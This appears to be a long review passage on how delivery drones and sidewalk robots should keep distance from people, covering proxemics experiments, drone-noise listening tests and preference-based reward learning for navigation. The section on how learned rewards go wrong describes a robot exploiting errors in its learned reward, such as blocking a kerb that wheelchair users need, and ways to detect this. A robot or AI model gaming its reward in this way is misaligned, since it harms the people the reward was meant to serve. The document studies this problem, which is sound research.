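Discomfort with the real drone halved over the first 43 centimetres and then fell slowly. A designer could reasonably conclude that an extra half metre of clearance reduces discomfort much more near the face than two metres away. But the drone always retreated, so some of the drop in discomfort may reflect relief that it was leaving.

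Bretin found no statistically significant difference between the real and virtual groups and concluded that virtual reality is a valid tool for such work if researchers reproduce the important features accurately. The pattern looks the same in both columns, but the virtual ratings are higher at every distance and about double the real ones from 1.2 metres outwards. With roughly 20 people in each group, a difference of that size can easily fail to reach statistical significance, so virtual reality is safer for comparing how much two behaviours bother people than for setting a distance in metres.

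In *Comparing Human-Robot Proxemics between Virtual Reality and the Real World*, Li and colleagues found that people preferred to be closer to a real robot than to a virtual one. This may be because people tend to underestimate distances in a headset, so they stop the robot farther away. Bretin cites a study by Kamide and colleagues in which people wanted about the same space from a humanoid robot in both settings.

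People can also let a virtual machine come closer than they would a real one. In *Modeling Human-Drone Proxemics in an Augmented Reality Environment*, Malm and Raimer (2026) used headsets to show participants a virtual drone in the real room. It flew at them from 21 angles, all roughly in front of them, and they signalled when it should stop. Some let it come so close that a real drone would have endangered them. Malm and Raimer suspected that these people knew the drone couldn't hurt them, and noted that some had imagined it was handing them a parcel. They discarded every stop closer than 45 centimetres, nearly 9% of the data. This is defensible for setting a safety limit, but it raises the average stopping distance and hides how much people vary.

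The 69 people who remained, 37 Swedish and 32 Vietnamese, stopped the drone at 0.97 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.32 metres and a maximum of 2.45 metres. The two countries' averages differed by about 5 centimetres. Differences between people were more than twice as large as the differences between one person's stops at different angles. Malm and Raimer could predict a person's stops fairly well from that person's other stops. Their predictions for someone new, based on height, age, gender and approach angle, were worse than guessing the group average every time. A drone that meets a stranger therefore can't work out the right distance from the stranger's appearance. It can either keep a generous distance from everyone or use some way of learning what each person wants.

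Personality may explain some of the variation in preferred distance. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) cites earlier work in which timid and nervous people wanted more distance from a robot. Robots can't detect timidity at a glance, and building them to do so would be troubling.

### Height and a personal space in three dimensions

Hall's zones cover only horizontal distance, which is adequate for a wheeled robot but not for a drone or a robot arm. Studies of drone height have produced conflicting results. *Beyond the Plane* (Ribeiro and Macharet, 2025) lists two studies that found no clear preference, one in which people came closer to a drone at 1.2 metres than at 1.8, one in which they preferred it between chest and eye level, and two in which they preferred it higher, either above eye level or between 1.9 and 3 metres up. Some of the disagreement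 probably comes from the task, since a person needs a drone within reach to take something from it but not to walk past it.

Ribeiro and Macharet propose a formula that gives a discomfort value between 0 and 1 for a robot at any point around a person. They had no measurements of discomfort at different heights, so they started from an international safety standard for robots that work beside people, which sets the maximum pressure a robot may exert on each part of the body. The limit is 65 newtons per square centimetre for the most sensitive part of the head, 110 for the torso, 140 for the hips and 130 for the legs. Dividing 65 by each limit gives discomfort values of 1 for the head, 0.59 for the torso, 0.46 for the hips and 0.50 for the legs. They also set the value to 1 at ground level, to keep robots off people's feet, and to 0 at 75 centimetres above the head.

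Between these six heights the formula takes a weighted average:

f(z) = Σ wₖcₖ / Σ wₖ, where wₖ = e^(−(z − μₖ)² / 2σₖ²)

Here *z* is the robot's height, *c* is the discomfort value of a body region, *μ* is the height of that region and *σ* sets how far the region's influence spreads. The closer the robot is to a region's height, the more that region counts. For a person 1.75 metres tall, the formula gives about 0.90 at head height (1.58 metres), 0.59 at chest height (1.10 metres) and 0.07 at 2.2 metres.

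The last step combines the height value with a value for the robot's position on the floor. Ribeiro and Macharet take the floor value from an older egg-shaped model in which discomfort extends farther in front of a person than to the sides or behind. They combine the two values using the geometric mean (the square root of their product). If the floor value is 0.5, a robot at head height scores √(0.90 × 0.5) = 0.67, one at chest height 0.54 and one at 2.2 metres 0.19, before a final rescaling. A very low value for either height or floor position keeps the combined score low.

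Engineers can compute with the formula, but its vertical part assumes that people's unease follows the limits on how hard a robot may press on a body. Unease about a robot that people can see but not feel might follow a different pattern. The value of zero above the head looks especially doubtful for drones, because Richardson residents complained about noise and privacy from aircraft flying far higher than that, and the formula includes neither factor. A stop-distance experiment at several heights could test the vertical curve directly.

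### Listening tests

The effects of sound and distance are hard to separate, since a drone gets louder as it gets closer. In Bretin's earlier experiments some participants moved away from the drone because of its noise, so the distance people prefer may partly depend on how much noise they will tolerate. If a headset plays the drone's sound too quietly, people may let it come closer than they would a real drone.

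In a listening test, people hear recordings of machines at known sound levels and rate how annoying each one is. The researcher can then draw one line through the ratings for drones and another through the ratings for vans, and measure the gap between them. Suppose that a van at 65 decibels gets an annoyance rating of 5 out of 10, a drone at 65 decibels gets 6.2, and each extra decibel adds 0.2 to the rating for either machine. The drone's extra annoyance is then worth 1.2 / 0.2 = 6 decibels, so people would find it as annoying as a van at 71 decibels, which is its equivalent level. Regulators can use the 6-decibel difference as a penalty when they set noise limits for drones.

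The finding that drones annoy people more than road vehicles at the same sound level goes back to a 2017 NASA test. In *Initial Investigation into the Psychoacoustic Properties of Small Unmanned Aerial System Noise*, Christian and Cabell examined whether a delivery drone's sound needs different treatment from a delivery truck's. They recorded four drones, weighing between 1.6 and about 8 kilograms, flying over microphones at 5 or 10 metres per second. They also recorded a hatchback, a utility van, a box truck and a step van (the boxy kind used for parcels) driving past at 10 metres per second, about 10 metres from the microphone.

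They then adjusted the volume of some recordings so that the drones and road vehicles covered a similar range of levels. Otherwise, any difference in annoyance could have come from loudness alone. They kept most of the range within 20 decibels because listeners who hear a very wide range tend to squeeze their ratings together. They played some recordings several times to check whether people rated the same sound consistently.

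Listeners found the drones more annoying than road vehicles at the same measured sound level. According to PetaPixel's *Camera Drones Sound More Annoying Than Any Vehicle, NASA Finds* (2017), the difference was equivalent to halving the distance to the cars. In the open, halving the distance to a small source raises the sound level by about 6 decibels, a fourfold increase in sound energy. NASA's researchers concluded that operators couldn't assume their drones would meet little opposition just because they were no louder than delivery vans.

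A city should be careful about applying a 6-decibel penalty to all drones, because the result holds only for the machines and conditions tested. Amazon's drone is nearly five times as heavy as the heaviest one in the test, and its larger rotors may sound quite different. Many of the recorded drones also flew at half the speed of the road vehicles, so they stayed within earshot for longer. The listeners were asked to judge sounds, whereas residents may be reading, talking or trying to sleep. In a later experiment, Bretin came closer to everyday conditions by having participants do an easy or a difficult memory task near a virtual drone at three volumes.

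In autumn 2022, NASA also ran a listening test remotely (Krishnamurthy, Rizzi and colleagues, 2023) to see whether the answers would match those from an earlier in-person test that had found a difference between drones and ground vehicles. Remote tests can recruit many more people, but researchers have to calibrate the equipment at a distance. If a participant's volume is 6 decibels too high, the error is as large as the difference found in the earlier test. This error should affect the comparison between drones and vans less than the ratings themselves, because it applies to both vehicles.

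### What makes a drone's sound annoying

A decibel figure measures how much sound there is, adjusted for the ear's sensitivity to different pitches, but leaves out much of what it sounds like. Acousticians mainly suspect tonality and fluctuation of affecting how people react to drone noise.

Tonality is the degree to which a sound has a distinct pitch. A whine is more tonal than the rush of tyres on a road. Each passing rotor blade disturbs the air, so a two-bladed rotor turning 100 times a second produces a tone at 200 hertz and fainter tones at multiples of that frequency. Listeners can pick out the tone even when it adds little to the overall sound level.

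Fluctuation is a rapid rise and fall in loudness or pitch. A drone stays level by constantly adjusting its rotor speeds, and it adjusts them more in gusty air. If one rotor produces a tone at 200 hertz and another at 203, the two tones drift in and out of step and the sound pulses three times a second. The sound of a car passing at a steady speed fluctuates much less.

To find out which feature of a drone's sound matters, a researcher has to change one at a time, which is almost impossible with real drones. Christian and Cabell included simulated sounds that could make this possible. The first was of a virtual quadcopter flying undisturbed, and the next three added drag, then turbulence, then the small differences between rotors that manufacturing produces. However, their published analysis covers only the real recordings, so it establishes a gap between drones and vans but not its cause,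 and removing the whine may not close that gap.

Changing the whole machine can change people's reactions much more. For *Cuddle-Fish*, Xu, Shao and colleagues (2025) built a soft, helium-filled robot that weighs 70 grams and flies by flapping its wings at most once a second. The 24 people who tried it felt safe, and some patted, stroked and hugged it without prompting. The robot differs from a propeller drone in noise, hardness, speed and shape, so the study can't show which of these differences people were responding to. It is also too light to carry a parcel. But the result suggests that people's wish to keep drones at a distance comes more from the propellers and noise than from flight itself.

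### Watching encounters on the street

Laboratory participants have agreed to meet a robot and know that someone is monitoring their safety. To study people who haven't agreed, researchers film pavements where robots already work and classify each encounter. Two people usually code the same footage separately, because they may disagree about whether a pedestrian politely gave way or jumped aside.

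The hardest part of measuring these reactions is deciding what counts as a conflict. Traffic engineers often use the time between one party leaving a spot and the other reaching it. It is a near miss if a robot reaches a spot one second after a pedestrian leaves it, but not if it arrives five seconds after. Time works better than distance when cyclists are involved. In 1.5 seconds a walker covers about 2 metres and a cyclist at 5 metres per second covers 7.5, so the same distance can be comfortable for a walker and alarming for a cyclist.

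In an invented example of 500 filmed encounters, 15 people come within 1.5 seconds of a robot's path and another 60 step aside early enough to avoid this. The conflict rate is 3%, which leaves out the 12% who stepped aside. *Walking with Robots* describes this kind of accommodation work. An operator who reported only the conflict rate could truthfully call the service safe even though pedestrians did much of the avoiding. Coders should therefore record who gave way, how early, and whether the person had room to step aside.

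When a company adds robots, the number of encounters goes up, so conflicts per hour can rise even if each robot behaves better than before. A council should therefore use conflicts per encounter to judge the robots' behaviour, and both measures to judge how much residents have to put up with.

### First meetings and later ones

Most of these experiments last an hour or less, but a delivery robot may pass the same people for years. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* cites a study in which people accepted shorter distances from a robot after the first session or two, with little change after that. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) describes another in which differences in distance between real and virtual settings shrank over time. Distances measured at a first meeting may therefore be larger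 than regular users prefer, and measuring after a practice session or two would give a better estimate of where they settle.

Novelty can also draw people closer. If researchers had run a stop-distance test on the crowds around the Dubai delivery robot at the world fair, they might have concluded that people want to be very close to a robot, when many of them only wanted to play with something new. The same curiosity may partly explain the hugs in *Cuddle-Fish*.

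A single session is an even weaker guide to how people will react to noise over time. A listener who rates one flyover as mildly annoying may react differently to the fiftieth that day, or to a flight every day for a year. People may stop noticing a sound they hear constantly, or they may start listening for it. The complaints from Richardson show that repeated flights don't reliably make people indifferent, though we can't tell from complaints alone how many neighbours got used to the flights.

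Long observation can also make people look more accustomed to a machine than they are. If the pedestrians who most dislike a sidewalk robot start taking another street, they drop out of the footage, and the average passing distance falls even if nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can guard against this by following the same people over time, including those who stop using the route.

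## Learning preferences from comparisons, demonstrations and corrections

Stop-distance and listening tests measure one reaction at a time, but a robot on a pavement has to balance several concerns at once. Passing half a metre farther from someone may take two more seconds or push the robot towards the kerb. To choose a path, its software needs a reward function that puts time, distance and other factors on a single scale. Designers can write that function themselves or have a computer learn it from people's judgements.

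Many designers still write the reward function by hand. The robot in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) earns reward for getting closer to its goal and for yielding when a pedestrian crosses its path. It gets the largest penalty when it keeps driving into someone who was visible ahead. Its designers picked the weights after trial training runs, to keep the reward terms in balance. That balance helps the robot learn, but the weights don't show how many seconds of delay a pedestrian thinks a wider berth is worth.

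Even designers who know what they want can fail to express it as a formula. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a small drone to fly continuous vertical loops. One of them wrote a reward for following the circle, staying in its plane and avoiding jerky commands, then compared pairs of simulated flights by eye. Excluding ties, the flight this person preferred also scored higher on the reward in only 60.7% of pairs, when chance would give about 50%. Merk and colleagues attribute this to qualities such as smoothness and timing, which an observer sees at once but can't easily write as a formula. Some of the gap may also come from inconsistency in the person's ratings. Still, a drone trained on 1,000 of these comparisons flew the loops outside simulation, and labelling and training together took under five hours.

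To learn a reward, designers collect judgements and fit a function that would explain them. They then choose further questions and refit the function until they trust it enough to train a robot or plan its paths with it.

### From comparisons to weights

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two behaviours in the same situation and picks the better one. This is easier than scoring each behaviour, because nobody has to decide what a 7 out of 10 means. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects these choices to rewards:

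P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

Here *R* is the reward of each behaviour. The formula has the same form as the logit model used in choice experiments, with reward in place of utility.

In an invented example, a robot can drive straight past a pedestrian or take a detour. Its intrusion is the distance by which it enters the pedestrian's personal space, so passing at 0.5 metres when the person wants 1.2 is an intrusion of 0.7 metres. One detour adds 1.5 seconds and reduces the intrusion by 0.7 metres, and 73 of 100 people prefer it to the straight path. Its reward is therefore about 1 higher than the straight path's, because 1 / (1 + e^−1) is 0.73. Another detour reduces the intrusion by the same amount but adds 4 seconds. Only 27 of 100 people prefer it to the straight path, so its reward is about 1 lower.

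If *d* is the value of avoiding a metre of intrusion and *t* the cost of a second's delay, the answers give two equations:

0.7*d* − 1.5*t* = 1

0.7*d* − 4*t* = −1

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 2.5*t* = 2, so the penalty per second is about 0.8. Substituting this back gives a penalty of about 3.1 per metre. A metre of intrusion is therefore equivalent to about 3.9 seconds, a ratio that a path planner can use directly.

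The estimate of how much extra time people would accept to reduce intrusion is less certain than it looks. With 100 answers to each question, sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 3.4 to 4.5 seconds. Two weights can also fit the answers to two questions exactly, so these data can't show whether the formula is wrong, but a third question could. The weights predict that 88% of people would choose a detour that takes 3 seconds longer and intrudes 1.4 metres less. If only 70% do, the second 0.7 metres probably matters less to people than the first. That would fit the results for Bretin's drone, where discomfort fell steeply over the first half metre and slowly after that.

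The delay that pedestrians accept when they judge these clips falls on the customer, who waits longer, and the operator, who loses money. Pedestrians might accept less delay if they were waiting for the food themselves.

Comparisons only reveal differences in reward. Adding 10 to every path's reward wouldn't change any predicted choice, so the learned rewards don't show whether people find even the best path acceptable. Someone who watches two clips of a robot on a pavement too narrow for it can prefer the clip where it moves more slowly and still find both unacceptable.

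Real systems have far more than two weights. Some use a list of measured features, such as clearance and smoothness, and learn a weight for each. Others feed camera images into a neural network that outputs the reward. Both fit their weights by maximum likelihood, as in a choice experiment. A list of features is easier to inspect, but the reward can't reflect a concern that nobody included. A network might learn such a concern from the images, but it is hard to tell what it has learned.

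Designers also have to decide how to handle people who have no clear preference between two options. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for this kind of learning, cites evidence that the computer learns more efficiently if people can answer "About Equal" and it learns from those answers. They are informative because they show where the trade-off balances. In the example, people should be evenly split over a detour of 2.75 seconds.

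The standard formula treats each option as a known outcome, but a robot often chooses between risks. A tight pass might go smoothly 99 times out of 100 and clip someone's bag once. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) tested how much this matters with simulated pedestrians and raters. Some raters weighed each outcome by its probability, while others followed cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people give rare events more weight than their odds warrant. The software learned preferences better when it assumed the correct type of rater. Because the study was simulated, it can't show which assumption suits real pedestrians, but an engineer who chooses the wrong one could mistake a strong fear of rare collisions for a general wish for more distance.

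### How one average hides a disagreement

The 73% preference for the shorter detour could come from 100 people with similar mild preferences. It could also come from two groups of equal size, such as people who walk with a stick and people who don't, with 95% of the first group and 51% of the second preferring the shorter detour. The formula gives a reward difference of about 1 in both cases, but fitting the two groups separately gives differences of about 2.9 and 0.04.

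Suppose the groups also split over the 4-second detour, with 50% of those with a stick in favour and 4% of the others, which again averages 27%. People with a stick then value avoiding a metre of intrusion at about 5.7 seconds, and the others at about 2.2. A robot that uses the pooled value of 3.9 accepts detours of up to 2.75 seconds to avoid 0.7 metres of intrusion. This suits neither group, because people with a stick would want it to accept up to 4 seconds and the others only about 1.5.

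Asking 10,000 people instead of 100 would produce a more precise estimate of the same misleading average. The designers have to decide in advance which differences between people might matter, record them with each answer, and fit a separate model to each group. If the data identify a wheelchair user only as "rater 14", the designers can't tell whether wheelchair users answer differently from other people.

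Even with separate weights for each group, someone has to decide which to use, because a robot usually can't tell which group a stranger belongs to. Malm and Raimer couldn't predict a new person's preferred distance from age, height or gender. Using 5.7 seconds for everyone would make some deliveries slower, while using 3.9 would give the people with most to fear from a collision less room than they want. There is a good case for the higher figure, but it rests on fairness and can't be derived from the comparisons. A council faces the same kind of choice when it decides which neighbourhoods drones fly over.

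### Learning from demonstrations

Researchers can have people steer the robot instead of asking them questions. Inverse reinforcement learning then searches for a reward function that would make what they did a good choice. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well.

Suppose a person steering with a joystick accepts a 2-second detour to avoid 0.7 metres of intrusion but declines a 4-second one. If they always act on their preferences, avoiding each metre of intrusion is worth between 2.9 and 5.7 seconds to them, and more demonstrations can narrow the range. Real drivers are less consistent, so the software usually assumes only that they are more likely to choose better paths.

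However, many reward functions can explain the same driving. A driver who passes a pedestrian on the right may be following a local custom, avoiding a puddle or keeping away from a dog. Comparing two clips that differ only in the side of passing would help separate these explanations. A demonstration is harder to interpret because it includes whatever happened to be on the pavement.

Early datasets were small. Kretzschmar and colleagues learned costs for considerate navigation from about an hour of demonstrations, according to *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (Karnan, Nair and colleagues, 2022). SCAND contains 8.7 hours of driving over 25 miles. Four people, two of them from the research team, steered a wheeled robot and a four-legged one around the University of Texas at Austin, including outside the football stadium on two game days. The recordings include joystick commands,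 camera images and laser scans. The researchers labelled each of the 138 trips with the situations it contained. Sidewalks appeared in 57 trips, large crowds in 27 and blind corners in only six.

Karnan and colleagues first used the data for imitation, which copies the driver's commands without working out a reward. In an indoor trial, 14 people watched a robot pass them while they stood still and while they walked towards it. On a five-point scale, they rated the robot 4.39 for consideration and 4.71 for safety when it used imitation, compared with 2.86 and 2.89 when it used a standard route planner. The planner was easy to beat because it was not designed to be considerate, but the ratings come from the people the robot was passing, which is rare in this literature.

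In SCAND, a classifier could also tell two drivers apart 74.48% of the time from ten-second recordings on a route both had driven. It may have picked up differences in the crowds on the day as well as in driving style. If the styles do differ, copying their average can be dangerous, because when one driver passes a pedestrian on the left and the other on the right, the average path runs into the pedestrian.

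The setting also limits the data. Karnan and colleagues warn that driving recorded in one American city may reflect regional habits, such as keeping right. The people on campus were mostly students and staff, so old people and small children were probably scarce. Pedestrians could also see the driver walking about two metres behind the robot, so they may have made way for it with less caution than they would for a robot on its own.

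Demonstrations are also expensive. *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* (2023) points to the cost of taking robots out and steering them through enough different encounters, and proposes recording people who wear the sensors as they walk. This is cheaper, but it teaches a robot to behave like a pedestrian, and people may not want a robot to come as close as a pedestrian would.

### Corrections and second opinions on SCAND

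A demonstration records what the driver did, but not whether it was good. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) lists the lack of recorded rewards as one of SCAND's weaknesses. Researchers have since asked people to judge the recordings.

*CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026) drew four possible paths on the robot's view at each of 187,920 moments from SCAND. One was the path the robot had taken, two were the same path rotated left or right, and the last followed a rater's hint about which side looked better. Eight raters compared the paths in pairs and picked the safer or more appropriate one, producing about 1.13 million comparisons. A neural network trained on these comparisons agreed with 87.66% of the human choices in a validation set.

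The researchers then used this learned reward to retrain three existing navigation programs, and compared them with the same programs trained to copy SCAND's drivers. On recordings held back for testing, near-collisions fell by 53.1% and clearance from obstacles rose by 23.3%. On a real four-legged robot, collisions and human interventions fell by 80.1%. These results are good evidence that using raters' judgments of a driver's path can make a robot safer, but weaker evidence about courtesy, because the raters watched through the robot's camera and the people it filmed were not asked for their views.

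A supervisor can correct a robot while it is driving. If the supervisor takes over and steers farther from a pram, the software can record a comparison in which the new path was preferred to the one the robot was about to take. Corrections cover situations the robot handles badly, which a skilled driver might never get into. However, a supervisor may step in to prevent a collision but not to stop the robot from passing people in a rude but harmless way. Software that treats every uncorrected pass as approved would wrongly learn that people don't mind the rude ones.

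### Choosing the next question

Every answer takes someone's time, so it helps to ask questions that could change the estimate. Suppose the designers think avoiding a metre of intrusion could be worth anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds of delay. People would probably accept a detour that avoids 1 metre of intrusion and adds 1 second, but that answer would rule out only a tenth of the range. Asking about a 5-second detour rules out half the range whatever the answer. Five questions that each halve the range would narrow it to about a third of a second, if people always answered accurately.

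Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied this idea to driving. They preferred comparisons to demonstrations because people find it hard to demonstrate or score some manoeuvres, such as aggressive driving. Their software kept a large set of possible weights and designed each pair of manoeuvres so that the person's answer would eliminate as much of the set as possible, which is called volume removal. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) explains that the software judges each pair by the less helpful of its two possible answers, so it avoids questions that help only if the person gives a particular answer. In simulated driving, the method found the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions, and Sadigh and colleagues then tried it with real people.

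Volume removal can also produce poor questions. It favours pairs where the software can't predict which option a person will choose, and these include pairs of almost identical manoeuvres. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) replaces volume removal with a rule that weighs how much the software would learn from an answer against how confidently a person could give one. Its method also starts from a few demonstrations and refines the result with comparisons, so that people don't have to answer questions about weights that nobody would plausibly have. According to *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), the newer rule gives consistently better results. Finding the best sequence of questions takes too much computation, so the software picks the best next question each time.

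Efficient questioning makes each mistake more harmful. If someone misreads the opening 5-second question and the software discards half the range, no later answer can restore it. Most methods therefore treat those values as less likely instead of ruling them out, but *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) still found several such methods highly vulnerable to false answers. Asking some questions twice gives some protection and uses a little of the time saved.

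Disagreement causes a similar problem. If the software pools answers from the two groups who value a metre at 5.7 and 2.2 seconds, they will contradict each other when asked whether a metre is worth 4 seconds. The software will treat the contradiction as noise and settle on a value in between. Active questioning therefore works best with one person or group at a time.

### HALO: yes-or-no questions about the robot's view

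In *HALO*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) trained a reward on 25 scenes from SCAND and 116 new ones. About 100 of the new scenes stopped just before the robot would have hit something or done something unsafe, because SCAND contained very few failures. For each moment, a rater said whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in danger or behaving badly. If the robot was in danger or behaving badly, the researchers replaced the driver's action with a correction, usually a slower speed and a sharp turn.

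A formula, rather than a person, then ranked many combinations of speed and turning. It always put the driver's action, or its replacement, first, and the answers determined how it ranked the alternatives. The researchers fitted the reward to these rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings by treating each one as a series of choices, in which the best option is picked first, then the best of those left, and so on. The questions were also about what the robot could do, rather than what the people around it would like it to do.

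The baseline was a hand-written reward based on distance to the goal, distance from obstacles and smooth driving. The researchers trained a wheeled robot on each reward with the same learning algorithm and ran ten trials in each of three places. With the learned reward, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 80%, 90% and 80% of trials. With the hand-written reward, it did so in 50%, 10% and 0%, even though it also had a laser scanner.

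Other results in the same study were weaker. With a different learning algorithm, the learned reward produced success rates of 10%, 70% and 10%. Adding the reward to a conventional planner lowered success from 80% to 70% outdoors and from 100% to 70% in low light, but raised it from 0% to 40% in a hallway with glass walls, which the laser scanner failed to detect. Seneviratne and colleagues report that the robot sometimes avoided an obstacle, then turned back into it once the obstacle was out of view. They judged the robot partly by how closely it followed a human driver's path. The improvement in basic navigation is convincing for one algorithm, but the study can't show that pedestrians liked the result because it did not survey them.

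### Asking for reasons

A comparison shows which path someone prefers, but not why. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) added questions about particular features to the comparisons, and in simulations this method learned the right reward much faster. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) had people tick reasons for each choice, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". A neural network then learned to predict both the choices and the reasons.

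With US Army support, they collected 350 comparisons in an off-road driving simulator with fixed obstacles and no people. They trained the simulated robot on a mixture of a hand-written task reward and the learned reward. In one test, the robot's success rate was 77.5% with the mixture and 67.5% with the task reward alone. Three annotators also compared the resulting paths without knowing which version had produced them. When the learned reward had a low weight, they preferred the version trained on choices alone in 33.1% of comparisons and the version trained on choices and reasons in 65.4%.

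The reasons may have contributed less than those figures suggest. The researchers also tried regularisation, which discourages the network from giving very large rewards or rewards that jump from one moment to the next. The annotators' preference was 68.3% with choices and regularisation alone, and 67.2% when reasons were added. The improvement in the robot's driving therefore seems achievable without reasons, but they are still worth collecting because they can reveal that two people chose the same path for different purposes.

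### Labels without people

*SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) replaces human raters with software that compares two short recordings of a simulated robot and labels one as better according to a fixed rule. A recording without a collision ranks above one with a collision. If both or neither contain a collision, the one in which the robot gets closer to its goal ranks higher. The software then adjusts the strength of the label based on how often the robot enters a danger zone around a pedestrian.

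The researchers trained a reward on 2,000 such comparisons and used it with three standard learning algorithms. The baselines included a hand-written reward and one learned from human labels. Each version drove through 500 simulated tests among six pedestrians, with these success rates:

| Learning algorithm | Hand-written reward | Human-labelled reward | Automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 93.4% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
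| CQL | 36.4% | 82.6% | 95.4% |
| TD3BC | 82.4% | 62.2% | 90.6% |

With IQL, the automatic labels led to six more successes in 500 than the hand-written reward, which could easily be chance, but the gains with the other two algorithms are large. The labels also take almost no effort to produce, and a rule avoids the inconsistency of human annotators, who can tire or change their minds.

But the rule gives very little weight to what most people would call social behaviour. Progress alone sets a label at 0.7 to 0.3, and the danger-zone adjustment can move it by less than 0.1. Suppose one robot spends a whole recording inside pedestrians' danger zones and ends up a centimetre closer to its goal than another robot that kept clear of everyone. If neither hits anybody, the rule still favours the intrusive robot by more than 0.6 to 0.4, though a pedestrian might well have favoured the other one.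 Over many comparisons, the adjustment will train the software to penalise closeness slightly.

Chen and colleagues describe their rule as a way to quantify broad social norms, and they attribute the weaker results of human labels to the subjectivity of annotators. But designers need subjective judgements to learn how people want a robot to behave. The tests also can't show whether the rule captures those preferences better than human labels do, because they measured success, collisions, unfinished trips and travel time. These measures are close to the criteria in the rule, so a robot that gave people more room and arrived later could only score worse. The simulated pedestrians followed a formula to avoid others, and nobody rated the robot's social behaviour. A real robot passed five people and reached its goal, which shows that the software works outside the simulator, but not whether those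 people were comfortable.

Automatic labels make sense where hardly anyone would dispute them, as when they rank a collision as worse than a delay. For distance and right of way, they amount to a hand-written reward, so a designer who uses them should check a sample against the choices of real pedestrians.

### How learned rewards go wrong

Ambiguous comparisons add noise to the learned reward. Raters often answer "can't tell" on them, or change their choice when they see the same pair again. Repeating pairs also separates ambiguity from disagreement. If each person gives the same answer twice but different people give different answers, the question was clear and their preferences differ. In *CHOP*, two raters judged each scene and agreed 79.3% of the time, but that figure alone can't show whether the remaining differences came from ambiguity or from differing preferences.

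Seneviratne and colleagues left "no preference" and "both bad" answers out of the training data in *CHOP*. Leaving out "no preference" loses some information about where a trade-off balances, but leaving out "both bad" loses more, because that answer may mean the robot should have waited or taken another street. Designers should at least count "both bad" answers by location, since a cluster on one narrow pavement suggests a problem that better weights won't fix.

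The raters may also not represent the people the robot will pass. In the golf-cart survey, passengers and pedestrians disagreed about who should give way, and a reward trained only on passengers' answers would have favored passengers. The usual accuracy test misses this failure because it uses more answers from the same raters, so researchers need to test the reward on comparisons by people the robot will pass. If a reward predicts 88% of the raters' choices but only 60% of those of wheelchair users on the route, it has learned the wrong group's preferences. The viewpoint shown to raters also matters, because someone watching through the robot's camera never experiences the robot coming up from behind.

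The most troublesome failure appears after training, when a robot searching for paths that maximise the learned reward can find ones that score well only because the reward is wrong. If the reward counts only seconds and metres of intrusion, for example, a robot could keep its distance from walkers by waiting on the dropped kerb that wheelchair users need, with no penalty for blocking it.

If a robot's learned score rises while people's opinion of it falls, it may be exploiting errors in the learned reward. Nayak and colleagues may have seen something like this. When they doubled the weight of a reward trained on choices alone, annotators' preference for the resulting paths dropped from 33.1% to 23.1%. If the reward had captured what people wanted, giving it more influence should have helped. With regularisation, the same change raised the preference from 68.3% to 81.8%, which fits the idea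 that the robot had been exploiting errors in the reward trained on choices alone. The study had only three annotators, so other explanations remain possible.

Designers can make such exploitation harder. In *CHOP*, Seneviratne and colleagues penalised the retrained program for straying too far from the original, which keeps it closer to behaviour that the raters had seen. This penalty also limits real improvements. Merk and colleagues trained five versions of the reward and measured where they differed. They gave the simulated drone a bonus for exploring those situations, so that it would produce useful new clips to compare. On a real pavement, it would be safer for the robot to slow down where the versions differ instead of exploring.

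The most direct protection is to keep asking people for comparisons during training. Merk and colleagues alternated between training the drone and collecting new comparisons, some of them between its latest flights and earlier ones. If a team did this with a sidewalk robot, pedestrians would see clips of the trained robot and would start to prefer other clips to the one where it is parked on the dropped kerb.

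## Building preferences into how ground robots move

A learned reward affects how a robot moves on the pavement only when the robot's planner, the software that decides where it goes next, uses the reward to choose between paths. The planner has to turn a figure such as 3.9 seconds of delay per metre of intrusion into steering and braking several times a second, with imperfect information about where people are and where they will go.

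### From sensing people to choosing a path

*From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for a four-legged robot. Software detects and tracks people in the camera images, and a laser scanner measures how far away they are. A neural network then predicts 20 possible ways they could move over the next 2.4 seconds, because a pedestrian may turn, stop or speed up.

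The software marks obstacles and predicted positions on a map of the ground, and gives less weight to positions further in the future. It then looks for several routes to the goal. An ordinary search returns only the shortest route, and considerate routes are often longer, so the software also sends some routes through points off to the side. It rejects routes that hit obstacles, removes near-duplicates and keeps three to six. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text, picks the most considerate one. A faster controller then follows that route and adjusts the robot's speed and direction when someone comes near.

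The robot chooses its route from a set of sampled paths, so it can avoid cutting through a group of people only if at least one of those paths does. Predicting how people will move makes bad samples less common. In ten test scenes, 39% of the sampled paths cut through a group when the software ignored future movement, but only 9% did when it looked 2.4 seconds ahead.

In a complete design, the robot also signals its intention through movement, lights or voice, so that people don't have to guess. Most planners carry out only the first part of each plan before making a new one, because people rarely do exactly what the software predicted.

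### A worked example of passing distance

Suppose a robot travelling at 1 metre per second can pass a standing person at 0.5 metres and reach its goal in 10 seconds, or pass at 1.2 metres and take 11.5 seconds. The planner adds a penalty of *w* seconds for each metre closer than 1.2. The two paths then cost

Direct path: 10 + 0.7*w*

Detour: 11.5

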